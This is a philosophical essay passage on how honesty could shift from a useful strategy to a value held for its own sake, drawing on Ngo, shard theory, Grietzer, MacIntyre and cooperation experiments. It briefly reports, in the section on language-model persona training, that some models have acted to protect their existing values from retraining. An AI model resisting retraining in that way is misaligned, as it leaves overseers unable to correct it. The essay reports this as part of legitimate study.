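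Ngo also distinguishes two ways a coalition can hold together. A coherent mind settles its conflicts and acts on the decision. A "well-founded" mind keeps a conflict between two parts from creating further conflicts inside each of them. He compares a country split into east and west, which can make peace along a border, with one where hostile factions live side by side on every street and the quarrel has to be dealt with in every neighbourhood. Repression can make a country or a person coherent, but it pushes dissent down to lower levels without removing it.

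The trader might stay honest by despising her every wish for money. She would be reliable, but also anxious about bargaining and unable to enjoy a profitable month. If she can admit she would have liked the tourist's money and still tell him about the flaw, she needs to police herself less to stay honest. One reader objected that some conflicts should spread. For example, employees should take sides if a manager is embezzling, and a body should fight a virus wherever it appears. A person with a cruel impulse may similarly do better to oppose it than to accept it.

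Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* describes virtues as "traits that govern cooperation between many agents" who also reinforce one another's virtues. Honesty lets the members of a group trust each other, which gives each of them more reason to stay honest. Ngo wrote this about groups of separate agents, but he thinks the same dynamics tend to recur at different scales. The trader's other motives could agree to an occasional safe lie only if her wish for quick money did not distort her judgement of which lies were safe. If a tenth of the lies she judged safe came to light, each lie she judged safe would bring in 5 but cost 6 on average, and a flat rule against lying would serve her better.

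### Are trained values cached strategies?

Ngo and Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, have argued about how much such traits explain. Ngo pointed out that people with different goals can trust each other if they share "procedural values", or ethics. For example, sellers in some small towns leave goods beside an honesty box and rely on passers-by to pay. Dai replied that ordinary game theory already explains this, because someone might see a thief, and in a small town the loss of reputation would far outweigh the gain of a free box of eggs.

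Dai accepted that people cannot calculate the best strategy every time and so may store, or cache, procedural values. This could explain why someone pays even when all the neighbours are on holiday, but he doubted that it matters much when the stakes are large. Ngo answered that "cached" is the wrong word, because groups instil these values in their members, for example through reinforcement, and people do not first work them out rationally. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to derive each agent's strategy from her final goals, as game theory does.

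Ngo is probably right about where these values come from, since few people reason their way to honesty as children. But his reply doesn't fully answer Dai, because a trained response can also fail when someone offers enough money. The trader's reliability depends on whether she recalculates when the temptation is large. The envelope game gives her partners a reason to hope that she won't, since large temptations are the ones that endanger them.

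### Are the parts more than a metaphor?

Talk of votes and bargains treats motives as though they were people. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of his 2001 book, Ainslie says that hyperbolic discounting is well established and that people sometimes speak of arguing with themselves. But he concedes that we experience ourselves as basically unitary. He also finds it surprising that, if grouping choices into sets is central to forming intentions, people have so rarely noticed it. One critic agrees with him that a commitment gets part of its force from what a present choice predicts about later ones, but rejects the idea of competing parties, whether interests or momentary selves.

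Shard theorists face a similar problem. They describe Alice, an atheist dating a religious man, Rick. Converting would serve her wish to please him, but her other values would oppose an open plan to convert. On their account, the part of her that wants to please Rick finds acceptable reasons to go to his church, such as respect or curiosity. She enjoys going, and eventually she believes. One reader asked how one part could hide this plan from another if both rely on the same picture of the world. Another reader explained the conversion without any plan. Alice is drawn to details that none of her motives oppose, such as sitting next to Rick, and each pleasant visit makes the next more likely.

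This second explanation also fits the trader. She may avoid the swindler because his company makes her uncomfortable, without any part of her predicting what he would do to her character. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to find motives that change tactics when something blocks their usual route, as a person with a goal would. *Shard Theory* describes its own hypothesis as likely to fail, and it has no good explanation of how people get better at learning from old mistakes. A 2024 essay also called *Shard Theory* compares the hypothesis with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory neglects "top-down" influences that may make learning less dependent on particular situations. This omission matters because the trader's honesty has to extend to her postal business and her tax return.

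The explanation needs only tendencies, not miniature agents. Different situations trigger different tendencies, and some of these tendencies affect which situations she gets into. "Resisting loss" then means that her wish for company keeps her among people who reward honesty, and her dislike of complications keeps her away from deals that require lies.

Language models have so far provided only indirect evidence about whether trained traits last. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models to adopt 11 different characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, and found clear and wide-ranging changes in what the models preferred. This is evidence that training can instil a character, but later training for something else might still remove it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares models before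 and after further training, though it measures how they respond to personas, which may differ from traits trained into them. The effects generally kept their direction, but their average strength afterwards ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the original level. In one model, a stage of training strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. Researchers have also seen some models act in ways that protect their existing values from retraining.

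### An end, or an entrenched means?

If the trader's motives sustain her honesty only while it helps satisfy them, her honesty is an entrenched means to other ends, however long it lasts. Shopkeepers might similarly protect a bus route only while it brings them customers.

Self-interested motives may also protect a motive that is about something else. A rich patron may support a doctor only because the hospital adds to his prestige, while the doctor cares about her patients. Similarly, the trader's wish for income may leave room for a concern that customers know what they are buying, and that concern need not be about income. Shard theory suggests how it could arise, since reward strengthens both her thought of the rent and her thought that the customer ought to know. She would then have a reason to be honest that does not depend on what honesty brings her, even if the concern would never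 have survived without her self-interested motives. Those motives explain only why she still has the concern, and she values honesty as an end because of what the concern is about.

A reply to Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between instrumental and terminal (final) goals with one between managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose someone who wants caffeine goes to get coffee, but the machine is broken, so she has tea instead. She would not want the goal of getting coffee to persist and make her go to a café anyway. The mind therefore manages such goals by confining them to a narrow task, ruling out some options and shutting them down when necessary. Unmanaged goals lack these controls, though goals can be managed to different degrees. Instead of managing a part of itself, the mind can also trust that part because it already values things like honesty and openness.

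On this proposal, the trader's wish for income at first controlled her honesty and could switch it off whenever a lie paid better. As that control fell away, her honesty became more like an end. Her other motives might benefit from this change, because checking every deal takes effort and customers may trust her less if they see her checking. Close control is also supposed to weaken the part of the mind being controlled, because measures that rule out a few bad options tend to rule out many good ones too. That claim rests on informal observation, but the idea suggests how the usefulness of honesty could lead the mind to stop treating it as a tool.

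Even so, a person can lose control of a goal without valuing it. A man who washes his hands forty times a day may hate doing it but be unable to stop. A person can also value a goal as an end while keeping it under control. The trader can care about the truth for its own sake and still keep quiet at a funeral. To find out whether she values honesty as an end, we still have to ask what she sees as a reason to be honest and whether she stands by that reason.

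### Would the same process entrench vices?

The same process would probably keep a ruthless disposition in place too. If the trader had grown up among smugglers, a reputation for ruthlessness might have brought her income, admiration and safety. Her desires for those three things would then have protected her ruthlessness, as similar motives protect her honesty. Ngo mentions honour cultures, whose members share values that make some kinds of cooperation look like weakness.

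In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2016) argues that the normal processes of bargaining may also produce people's "deep attachment" to their addictions. One of these processes is treating present choices as test cases. This protects the trader's rule while she keeps it, but a drinker who has lapsed several times may take each new lapse as proof that she will never stop, and so see little point in refusing the next drink. *Shard Theory* describes people who alternate between carefully avoiding the bar and drinking heavily once inside. Their other motives can keep them away from alcohol, but don't stop them from drinking when it is in front of them.

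Honesty has some advantages over such vices. It serves many motives at once, whereas heavy drinking satisfies a few at the expense of most others, which then work against it. Honesty also serves other people's interests, and even a swindler prefers honest suppliers. Ngo adds that virtues are harder to argue away, because someone who decides by consequences can talk herself into a white lie more easily than someone committed to honesty. But this resistance to argument isn't unique to virtues. A man committed to avenging every insult is also hard to dissuade, and in a town that admires him, his income, friendships and pride may all depend on his staying that way.

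## When does acting on a disposition strengthen it?

A disposition is self-promoting if acting on it tends to strengthen it and to create further occasions for it. For example, a man who avenges an insult often provokes another one to avenge. Honesty can also be self-promoting. When the trader tells a customer about a flaw in her goods, she becomes slightly more likely to do the same next time, and the customer may send her his neighbours.

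Peli Grietzer, who writes about what values to give AI systems, argues that much of what people value for its own sake has this property. He set out the idea in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023) and developed it in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). These values have the form "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Someone who values kindness this way tries to bring about more kindness by kind means. Grietzer's argument starts from the work of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

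### Playing chess for candy

MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who badly wants candy but has no wish to learn the game. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find reasons to play in chess itself, in its particular kind of analysis, imagination and competition, and that if he cheats after that, he defeats only himself.

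Chess is what MacIntyre calls a practice. He means a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people who try to meet those standards develop their abilities and their understanding of what the activity is for. Farming and architecture are also practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

A practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it or in something very like it. They need experience to recognise these goods. A practice may also bring external goods such as money and fame, which people can get in other ways and usually have to compete for. When W. G. Grace transformed batting, he enriched cricket for everyone who played it, whereas one player's prize money doesn't benefit the others.

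MacIntyre provisionally defines a virtue as an acquired quality that helps people achieve internal goods, which they cannot achieve without it. Honesty qualifies because learners have to listen to criticism and answer it truthfully. He also thinks lies change relationships whether or not the liar intends them to. If a man tells one friend the truth about a death and lies about it to another, he can't claim to have the same friendship with both.

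This suggests that a means can become an end other than by association. The candy keeps the child at the board long enough to discover something he could not have appreciated beforehand, rather than lending its own value to chess. Profit might likewise keep the trader dealing honestly. After years of this, she may find that she likes being able to advise a customer who is right to believe her. If she deceived him skillfully, she could keep his business but would no longer have that relationship.

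MacIntyre only hopes that the child will change, and gives no evidence of how often children do. He also accepts that great chess players can be mean-spirited. Such players rely on other people's virtues to keep the practice going, so a practice can flourish even if some of its members never come to care about its internal goods.

### How good mathematics leads to more

Grietzer's main example of a self-promoting practice comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 qualities that mathematicians admire, including rigour, beauty, usefulness and good teaching. No single ranking covers them all, but Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in others. He tentatively suggests that there may be a general notion of good mathematics.

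He illustrates this with Szemerédi's theorem, by which any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29) of any finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured this after asking a sharper question about an earlier theorem. Endre Szemerédi's proof was hard to follow, but it produced a new tool for studying large networks, which others used on many unrelated problems. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers each found different proofs, which also produced new methods. Ben Green and Tao later drew on several of these approaches to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any finite length.

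Tao chose a famous success as his example, and he admits that it is hard to predict without hindsight which work will lead to more. He also describes how a field can decline while its researchers stay busy, for example by endlessly polishing proofs of classical results. Contact with other fields usually corrects this. His example shows that excellent work can lead to more excellent work, but not how reliably.

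Grietzer's essay also treats virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices, but ones without a field of their own, since a person can do almost anything kindly or unkindly. Because kindness isn't confined to one field as mathematics is, more depends on how a kind person chooses between being kind now and making kindness more common later.

### A formula for promoting kindness kindly

Grietzer describes this choice with two bounded functions, meaning functions that can never exceed a fixed limit. The worth of an act *a* is

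*U*(*a*) = *f*(*k*) + *g*(*K*),

where *k* is how kind the act is and *K* is the total kindness the agent can expect of her own later acts if she does it. The limit on *g* is lower than the limit on *f*. Suppose the limits are 3 and 10, and that the man at the next stall falls ill.

| What the trader could do | Kindness of the act | Her later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mind his stall all day | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
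| B: mind it in the morning, then start a relief fund for sick traders | 7 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| C: buy his stall for far less than it is worth, and give the profits to the poor for years | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She chooses B, giving up a little kindness today because the fund will help her be kind in future. She would choose A if she considered only the present act, and C if she simply maximised her later kindness. The formula caps the value to her of later kindness at 3, which is too little to make up for what C does to her neighbour.

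Under the formula, a cruel act can still be the best choice. If the kindest act available scored 2 and did nothing for the future, C would score higher, 3 to 2. The trader therefore refuses C only because she has a much better option. Grietzer also mentions a fuller version with a third term for other people's later kindness.

One of his two main reasons for favouring kind means so heavily is that people who override a practice to improve it have to rely on their own theory of what would be best for it, which may be wrong. When scientists spread what they believe by publishing research, other scientists can find their mistakes, but bribes and slander can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries.

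His other reason is that success strengthens whatever means produced it. He imagines a democratic government that sets up a secret police to find enemies of democracy, and increases its funding whenever it convincingly reports one. The police may grow until they distort the government's whole effort. Similarly, if the trader makes honest dealing more common by spreading false rumours about a dishonest rival, her success reinforces her lying, whereas achieving the same thing by opening her accounts to customers reinforces her openness. Promoting a disposition by acting on it therefore has an advantage in any mind that learns by reinforcement.

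### What has to be true for this to work

A value of this form is practical only if acting on it tends to promote it. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. For kindness, it requires that a person almost always has a very kind option that also does a lot to promote kindness. The kindest act need not promote kindness most. The condition applies only to ordinary circumstances, and Grietzer gives an exception from mathematics. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematics in return for a leading mathematician doing some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than an excellent proof.

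According to the 2023 post, self-promotion has two main requirements. First, reinforcement has to generalise, so that rewarding kind acts in some situations makes a person more likely to act kindly in situations new to her. Second, kind acts have to create means for further kind acts. Grietzer illustrates the second requirement with a person who wants to be a great actor. She could become President of the United States and use her fame to attract good directors. But she could also start in a regional theatre, where acting well would bring her better directors, who would improve her acting and her reputation. The second route lets her keep acting while she gains what she needs for it.

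A made-up example shows why both requirements matter. Suppose each honest deal brings the trader 1.5 new dealings through recommendations, dishonest deals bring none, and she is honest in 60 per cent of the new dealings. Each honest deal then leads to 0.9 more on average, and a chain that starts with one honest deal dies out after about ten. If practice makes her honest in 80 per cent of new dealings, each honest deal leads to 1.2 more on average, and honest dealing can keep growing until she runs short of customers or time. But if each honest deal brought only one new dealing, the chain would die out even if she were honest in 80 per cent of them.

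The disposition also has to compete with her other motives, or shards. Grietzer thinks it can if it meets the first two requirements. In the 2026 essay he adds that AI systems in training must always be able to become more capable without losing the desired trait. He compares this to a manager in an engineering firm. The most effective managers may be ruthless, but a nice manager can still improve, because there are many effective ways of managing nicely. Similarly, the trader can get better at choosing stock and judging demand without becoming less honest.

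Cooperation often meets these requirements. Paying a new supplier in advance gives him a chance to prove trustworthy, and if he does, the trader can trust him with more next time. Her reputation attracts people who want honest partners, while cheats look for easier victims. The people she deals with are then more honest than average, so she loses less by being honest. But these effects depend on her surroundings, because cooperators do badly when they are rare or when others cannot recognise them, as in Gauthier's calculation. In a town of swindlers, her openness might mainly attract people who want to exploit it.

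### Usefulness as a sign of final value

If honesty brings the trader credit, friends and peace of mind, these benefits may seem to explain why she thinks honesty is good in itself. Grietzer says that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, tend to reason this way. When they find that freedom makes people healthier and more comfortable, they suspect that counting freedom as a further good would count the same benefits twice. They conclude that freedom is valuable only as a means, and that treating it as an end is a useful rule of thumb.

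If the things we value help to produce one another, Grietzer takes that as evidence that we are right to value them and that they belong to a larger whole worth having. Tao reasons this way about mathematics. He takes the fruitfulness of good mathematics as a sign that elegant proofs and clear explanations are aspects of a single kind of excellence, rather than as evidence that good mathematics is only a means to them. Similarly, people who defend research in quantum physics often point to the technology it made possible, but they don't mean that the technology is all that makes the research worthwhile.

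Grietzer argues that anyone who defends a value for its own sake can face a dilemma. If she says that the value has nothing to do with any benefit, she sounds dogmatic. If she mentions benefits, she invites others to say that only the benefits matter.

This is a good reply to the claim that usefulness rules out final value. The trader can learn how much honesty has benefited her without concluding that it is merely a tool. But usefulness is weak evidence that something does have final value, because something that is only a means can be just as useful. Money helps people get most other things they want, and it can earn more money, yet most philosophers would deny that it is good for its own sake. Grietzer could answer that self-promotion is only a necessary condition for final value, but would then have to explain what else distinguishes honesty from money.

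### Is the definition circular?

One reader of the 2023 post called the idea meaningless or tautological and warned that it would lead to circular arguments or an infinite regress. Grietzer replied by pointing to the formula and to his definition of self-promotion. This answers part of the objection, because the formula doesn't define kindness but takes a rating of each act's kindness as given, and the claim that kind acts lead to more kind acts is factual and could be false.

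The difficulty returns where fruitfulness is part of the rating itself, as when a piece of mathematics is good partly because it leads to more good mathematics. Grietzer suggests a comparison with PageRank, a method of ranking web pages in which a page counts for more if important pages link to it. Such a definition refers to itself but can still give definite answers. In a simplified version, let honesty be worth 1 in itself plus half the worth of the trust it creates, and let trust be worth 2 in itself plus half the worth of the honesty it encourages:

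*h* = 1 + *t*/2 and *t* = 2 + *h*/2.

The only solution is *h* ≈ 2.67 and *t* ≈ 3.33. But if neither has any worth of its own, both come out at zero, because mutual support can only increase existing value, not create it. Grietzer himself doubts that such a method could fully explain how people come to value these larger wholes.

A reader commenting on the Substack posting of Grietzer's 2026 essay *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* argues that if a machine's nature is simply to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which gives the machine no guidance. The formula helps only when *x* already has some content.

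### Feuds and corruption

Vengefulness and corruption are self-promoting too. A killing in a feud hardens the killer and gives the victim's family a reason to take revenge. An official who takes bribes needs colleagues who will keep quiet, so he promotes others who take them. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* asked whether the honour on its list of virtues was the kind that causes killings. A duellist could promote that kind of honour by means he considers honourable.

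Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves. His material efficacy condition partly excludes them, because it requires a practice's excellence to go with many other things that already seem valuable. Good mathematics brings clear proofs and useful methods, for example, whereas a feud gets people killed. In the simplified calculation, if each act of revenge is worth −2 in itself and leads to another that counts for half, the first act's total worth is −4, so self-promotion makes it worse. But this result depends on first judging revenge to be bad, and the duellist would judge it differently.

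MacIntyre's remark about mean-spirited chess players suggests another difference between virtues and vices. Corrupt officials need one another to be honest enough to keep their bargains, whereas honest traders don't need anyone to be corrupt. That may make corruption less stable, but it can still last for generations. So self-promotion, like the bargaining between motives, can entrench vices as well as virtues.

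### Does some other motive produce the virtue?

Another objection is that a virtue doesn't motivate anyone. In the online discussion *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, one participant argued that a virtue is only "the policy generated by the motivator". A programmer could build a loyal friend by writing a separate response for every situation, but the programmer would then be doing most of the thinking. An agent that pursues an outcome has a general way to use its intelligence, which is to work out which act best achieves that outcome. The participant knew of no equivalent method for virtues.

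A second participant replied that virtue includes practical wisdom, which requires understanding consequences. The original questioner described an agent who mainly cares about being a good friend and plans for results within that concern, as when organising a birthday party. The critic answered that this approach still needs some rule for turning intelligence into virtuous choices. Grietzer's formula offers one, but it leaves the difficult task of rating acts to the agent's judgement.

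The second participant also claimed that any agent that makes decisions has an implied utility function, a scale on which it always chooses the highest-scoring option. Grietzer accepts that any policy can be described this way, but the description may not match the agent's motive. In the critic's example, true virtue is eating ice cream. An agent doesn't notice that one option includes ice cream and chooses money instead, so an observer infers that she prefers money. When she becomes more intelligent and chooses the ice cream, she scores worse on the observer's scale, though she has only become better at pursuing what she already wanted.

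A virtue can also be hard to restate as a desired outcome. The critic described an agent that should report certain facts accurately but may change the facts if its goal is only that the report match them. Suppose a customer wrongly thinks a length of cloth has a hole in it. A trader who wanted only the customer's belief to match the cloth could cut a hole. An honest trader would tell him the cloth is sound, because she cares about how the match comes about, as "promote *x* *x*-ingly" implies.

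None of this shows that honesty is the trader's underlying motive. Grietzer says his formula describes how a value influences behaviour and need not be represented anywhere in the agent's mind. As in the envelope game, the trader's choices could fit the formula whatever her reasons.

### Would ordinary rewards produce such a value?

In the 2023 post, Grietzer was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement would produce a value with this two-part structure, even for a trait that met all his requirements. He thought many human values seem to have the structure, and took that as a sign that it is fairly natural. But he thought it might depend on an especially sophisticated reward mechanism, or on something particular to human minds and surroundings. His main claim was that once an agent has such a value, the value can develop and withstand competition from the agent's other values.

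Customers can reward only the honesty they notice, so their business might teach the trader to look honest and to cheat where they can't check. An internalised standard could prevent that, as could the discovery MacIntyre hopes the chess player will make.

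## What have experiments with people found?

Researchers can test single links in the explanation over minutes or weeks, but they can't follow a trader for twenty years while changing only how much the trader gains from honesty. In some experiments, they have let people learn to cooperate where it benefited them and then watched how they treated strangers. In others, they have hurried people's decisions to see what they do without thinking, or rewarded children for helping and then stopped the rewards.

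### Does cooperation carry over to where it does not pay?

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) gave people less than twenty minutes' experience of either a setting where cooperation paid or one where it did not. In the first experiment, 96 people in a Harvard laboratory played a series of prisoner's dilemmas for money. For 44 of them, cheating a cooperative partner paid 5, while cooperating paid 4, and the chance of another round with the same partner was seven in eight. If the partner never cooperated again, a cheater gained 1 immediately and could expect to lose 21 later. For the other 52, cheating paid 6 and the chance of another round was only one in eight, so a cheater gained 2 and could expect to lose about 0.43. The first group learned to cooperate most of the time, and the second learned to defect.

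Everyone then played several games once each with anonymous partners. The simplest was the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give another, who has no say. People from the cooperative setting gave 22.7 per cent on average, and those from the other setting gave 9.5 per cent. In a trust game, players decided how much to return to a partner who had entrusted them with money. Those from the cooperative setting returned 33.7 per cent, and the others returned 22.1 per cent.

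This result supports the second step of the explanation, in which learning strengthens something more general than a routine. The players chose between options labelled A and B in the first stage and divided sums of money in the second. No particular movement or choice carried over, so the players must have brought some broader inclination or expectation to the second stage.

Peysakhovich and Rand tried to rule out expectations about other people as the reason for the higher giving. People from the cooperative setting did expect partners in the trust game to return more, 48 units compared with 33 in the other group. In a dictator game, the recipient does nothing, so the giver has no behaviour to predict. But a giver might still be kinder to someone she thinks is kind, and both players had been through the same first stage. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 237 people online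 and told them that the recipients had not taken part in the first stage. Giving was again higher after the cooperative setting, at 27.4 per cent compared with 16.5.

The researchers gave the cooperative players less money to start with, and these players finished the first stage with slightly less than the others, so they weren't simply richer either. Mood was also similar in the two groups, at 3.45 and 3.29 on a five-point scale. But the researchers asked only half of the participants about it, and only at the end, when any difference might have faded.

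They explain the result by the social heuristics hypothesis. Rules of thumb that usually benefit people in daily life become quick default responses, and people adjust them to the case at hand when they reflect. When nobody can reward or punish a choice, reflection should therefore make people more selfish. The first stage should then have less effect on people who stop to think.

To test this, the researchers set three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, ten printers take ten seconds to print ten pages, and participants had to say how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages. The tempting answer is 50 seconds, but the right answer is 10. Carry-over was clear among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong but not significant among the 31 who got all three right, and the difference between the groups was significant.

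That supports Rachlin's objection that carry-over alone cannot explain the trader's honesty with the tourist, since she knows he is leaving. Still, 31 people are too few to show that reflection removes the effect completely.

The experiment also lacked a group that skipped the first stage, so it cannot show whether the cooperative setting made people more generous or the other setting made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans would ordinarily behave like the people from the cooperative setting, because their institutions usually reward cooperation. If so, the experiment mainly showed how quickly a harsh setting can suppress a disposition people already had, which would count against the idea that such dispositions are well protected.

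### Do people adopt a norm or only a way of acting?

Someone who has internalised honesty usually objects to other people's dishonesty as well as avoiding her own. In a second experiment, with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand let participants pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had been selfish towards a third person. People from the cooperative setting spent more to punish selfishness. The researchers take this as evidence that participants had adopted a norm. People's generosity in such games does not predict how much they punish, so a simple habit of giving would not explain the result.

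Later work casts some doubt on this. In *From Good Institutions to Good Norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2016) found that, among 707 people, those who lived under better institutions gave more in a dictator game. But the quality of their institutions had little relation to how much they would pay to punish a stranger's selfishness. Because people under good institutions may differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran an experiment in which a central authority punished uncooperative players. Participants who had played under the authority later gave more to strangers than those who had played without it, but the authority had no significant direct effect on how much they punished. Cooperation therefore seems to carry over more reliably than the willingness to punish selfishness.

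Engl and colleagues tested whether a rule in one game affects how people play another game without it. Participants could contribute points to a common pool in two simultaneous games, and in some cases one game had a compulsory minimum contribution of 20 points. According to the American Economic Association, the rule also raised contributions in the game without it, mainly because people who were already contributing gave more. They had a stronger preference for cooperating and more confidence that others would cooperate, but they did not become more trusting in later games. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants, by contrast, were more likely to agree that most people can be trusted after the cooperative setting.

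### How long does the carry-over last?

Peysakhovich and Rand did not follow their participants beyond the session. They cite two other studies in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that rewarded cooperation until the experimenters changed the rules. Cooperation then dropped sharply, reaching a very low level within part of a session, although people's first choices after the change were more cooperative than their later ones. A cached value would behave this way when the rewards stop.

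Some evidence also suggests that the same thing happens to dispositions people bring from outside the laboratory. In one experiment, participants came to the laboratory twice to decide whether to share money with anonymous strangers, with no prospect of payment or a better reputation. This experience reduced their intuitive cooperation.

Peysakhovich and Rand reply that people who live among others who reward cooperation learn every day to cooperate, and carry this habit over to the few occasions when it brings no reward. This plausibly explains why people in well-run towns are decent to strangers. But it also implies that the trader would soon start cheating tourists if her regular customers stopped rewarding her honesty. The four-step explanation predicts that she would stay honest, because by its last step her honesty no longer depends on her customers.

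### Is cooperation the intuitive response?

The social heuristics hypothesis also predicts that people who usually profit from cooperating will cooperate more when they have no time to think. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported such a result in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In one of their experiments, students in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so a student got back only 50 cents for each dollar she put in. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried students contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

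However, many students had not kept to the limits, and the researchers left them out of this comparison. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

For *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat the experiment with 3,596 people. They published their plan in advance, which was to compare everyone assigned to the two conditions. In that comparison, hurried participants contributed 0.37 points less than the others, which is effectively no difference. But 65.9 per cent of the hurried participants had taken more than ten seconds. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, the hurried participants contributed 10.37 points more.

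Excluding people who respond too slowly can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 40 in every 100 people naturally decide fast and give 70 per cent of their money, that the other 60 decide slowly and give 50 per cent, and that hurrying has no effect on what anyone gives. People told to hurry and people told to wait ten seconds will then both give 58 per cent on average. If the experimenters exclude the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 70 per cent. Almost everyone in the other group can wait ten seconds, so its average stays close to 58, and the hurried group appears about 12 points more generous.

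*Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (Rand, 2017), by the lead researcher of the original study, makes the case for excluding participants who were told to hurry but did not. If they are two thirds of the group told to hurry, including them will hide most of any real effect. Rand calculates that the replication is compatible with a true effect of up to about 5.5 points. He also suspects that the countdown timer, which the organisers had added on his advice, affected the results. Participants who saw it reach zero could still change their answers, and some may have become confused or annoyed, or started to deliberate.

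Rand also checked whether the participants who hurried successfully were more cooperative to begin with. They were more often men, but men gave slightly less than women. When he adjusted for all the characteristics the laboratories had measured, such as trust and experience of similar games, the difference between the conditions remained at 11.8 points. This makes bias from those characteristics less likely but cannot exclude bias from unmeasured ones, and he accepts that the replication leaves the question open.

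### What do the combined results show?

Besides using time pressure, researchers have made people rely on intuition by giving them something to memorise while they decide, tiring them with a demanding task first, or asking them to trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. When cooperating could not benefit the participants, those who relied more on intuition cooperated 17.3 per cent more, a difference of about 6 percentage points. When cooperating could benefit them, intuition made no significant difference. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern.

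Other researchers later combined 82 results, including those from the 21 laboratories, and counted everyone who had taken part. The average effect was 2.19 points. Most of it came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. This instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six experiments, the average was 1 point and not reliably different from zero. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity, so these six experiments are doubtful evidence about intuition. Studies in which more people followed the instructions did not find larger effects, though Rand's explanation would lead us to expect them.

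An effect this small is very hard to study, because a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point.

Supporters of the hypothesis point to experiments that solved the problem of slow responses. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) improved the time-pressure procedure so that most people kept to the limits, and checked that participants understood the game. They found more cooperation under time pressure. Evans and Rand (2018) report that two studies avoided the problem by letting people practise first, and both found that deliberation reduces cooperation. They also cite a field experiment in which time pressure increased cooperation outside the laboratory.

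The form of the choice may matter too. One experiment compared contributing to a common resource with preserving one that already existed. People cooperated less when they had to preserve the resource, and their intuitive response in that case was selfish. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cooperate by default in every situation.

Results for simple giving are no clearer. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and finds that intuition has almost no overall effect on altruism, though different groups of people may respond in opposite ways. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviews a wider range of behaviour, including truth telling, and concludes that intuition favours rules of thumb related to self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming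 others, especially when harming them could be risky for themselves. The trader's first impulse might then be to avoid a quarrel with the customer, and she would have less reason to fear one with a tourist who is about to leave.

In 2026 the question is still open, but the evidence is against a large, general effect of haste on cooperation. What remains in dispute is whether intuition favours cooperation in particular settings or among particular people. (People may still trust someone who cooperates without calculating, but that depends on what a quick choice reveals about her, not on which choice most people make quickly.)

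We can learn little about the trader's reasons from how fast she decides. Even if cooperation were everyone's first impulse, it could still be no more than a habit or a cached value. And someone who values honesty for its own sake may need a moment to see that keeping quiet about the dye would mislead a customer.

### Can a reward weaken the motive it pays?

The first two steps of the explanation assume that rewarding honesty makes people more honest. In the simple learning model, a child who was once given toys for helping should later help at least as readily as one who never was. Suppose a child gets an internal reward of 0.6 from helping, and an adult adds a toy worth 1. Her stored estimate of the value of helping rises towards 1.6. When the toys stop, it falls back towards 0.6, but never below it.

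In 2008, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested how rewards affect helping in 20-month-old children. An adult repeatedly needed objects he couldn't reach, and the children handed them to him. Some children received a small toy each time they helped, some received praise, and some received nothing. When the adult later needed help again but gave no rewards, the children who had received toys helped less often than the others. The groups were small, but the result is striking because most children of that age help without any reward.

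Rewarding people for something they already enjoy can make them do it less later, which psychologists call the undermining effect. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found it in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or had received one as a surprise.

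In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on how rewards affect motivation. Most measured how long people continued with an activity in their free time after the rewards had stopped. Rewards for taking part reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Unexpected rewards did not reliably reduce it, and praise increased it by 0.33, though not for children. Material rewards reduced it more for children than for college students.

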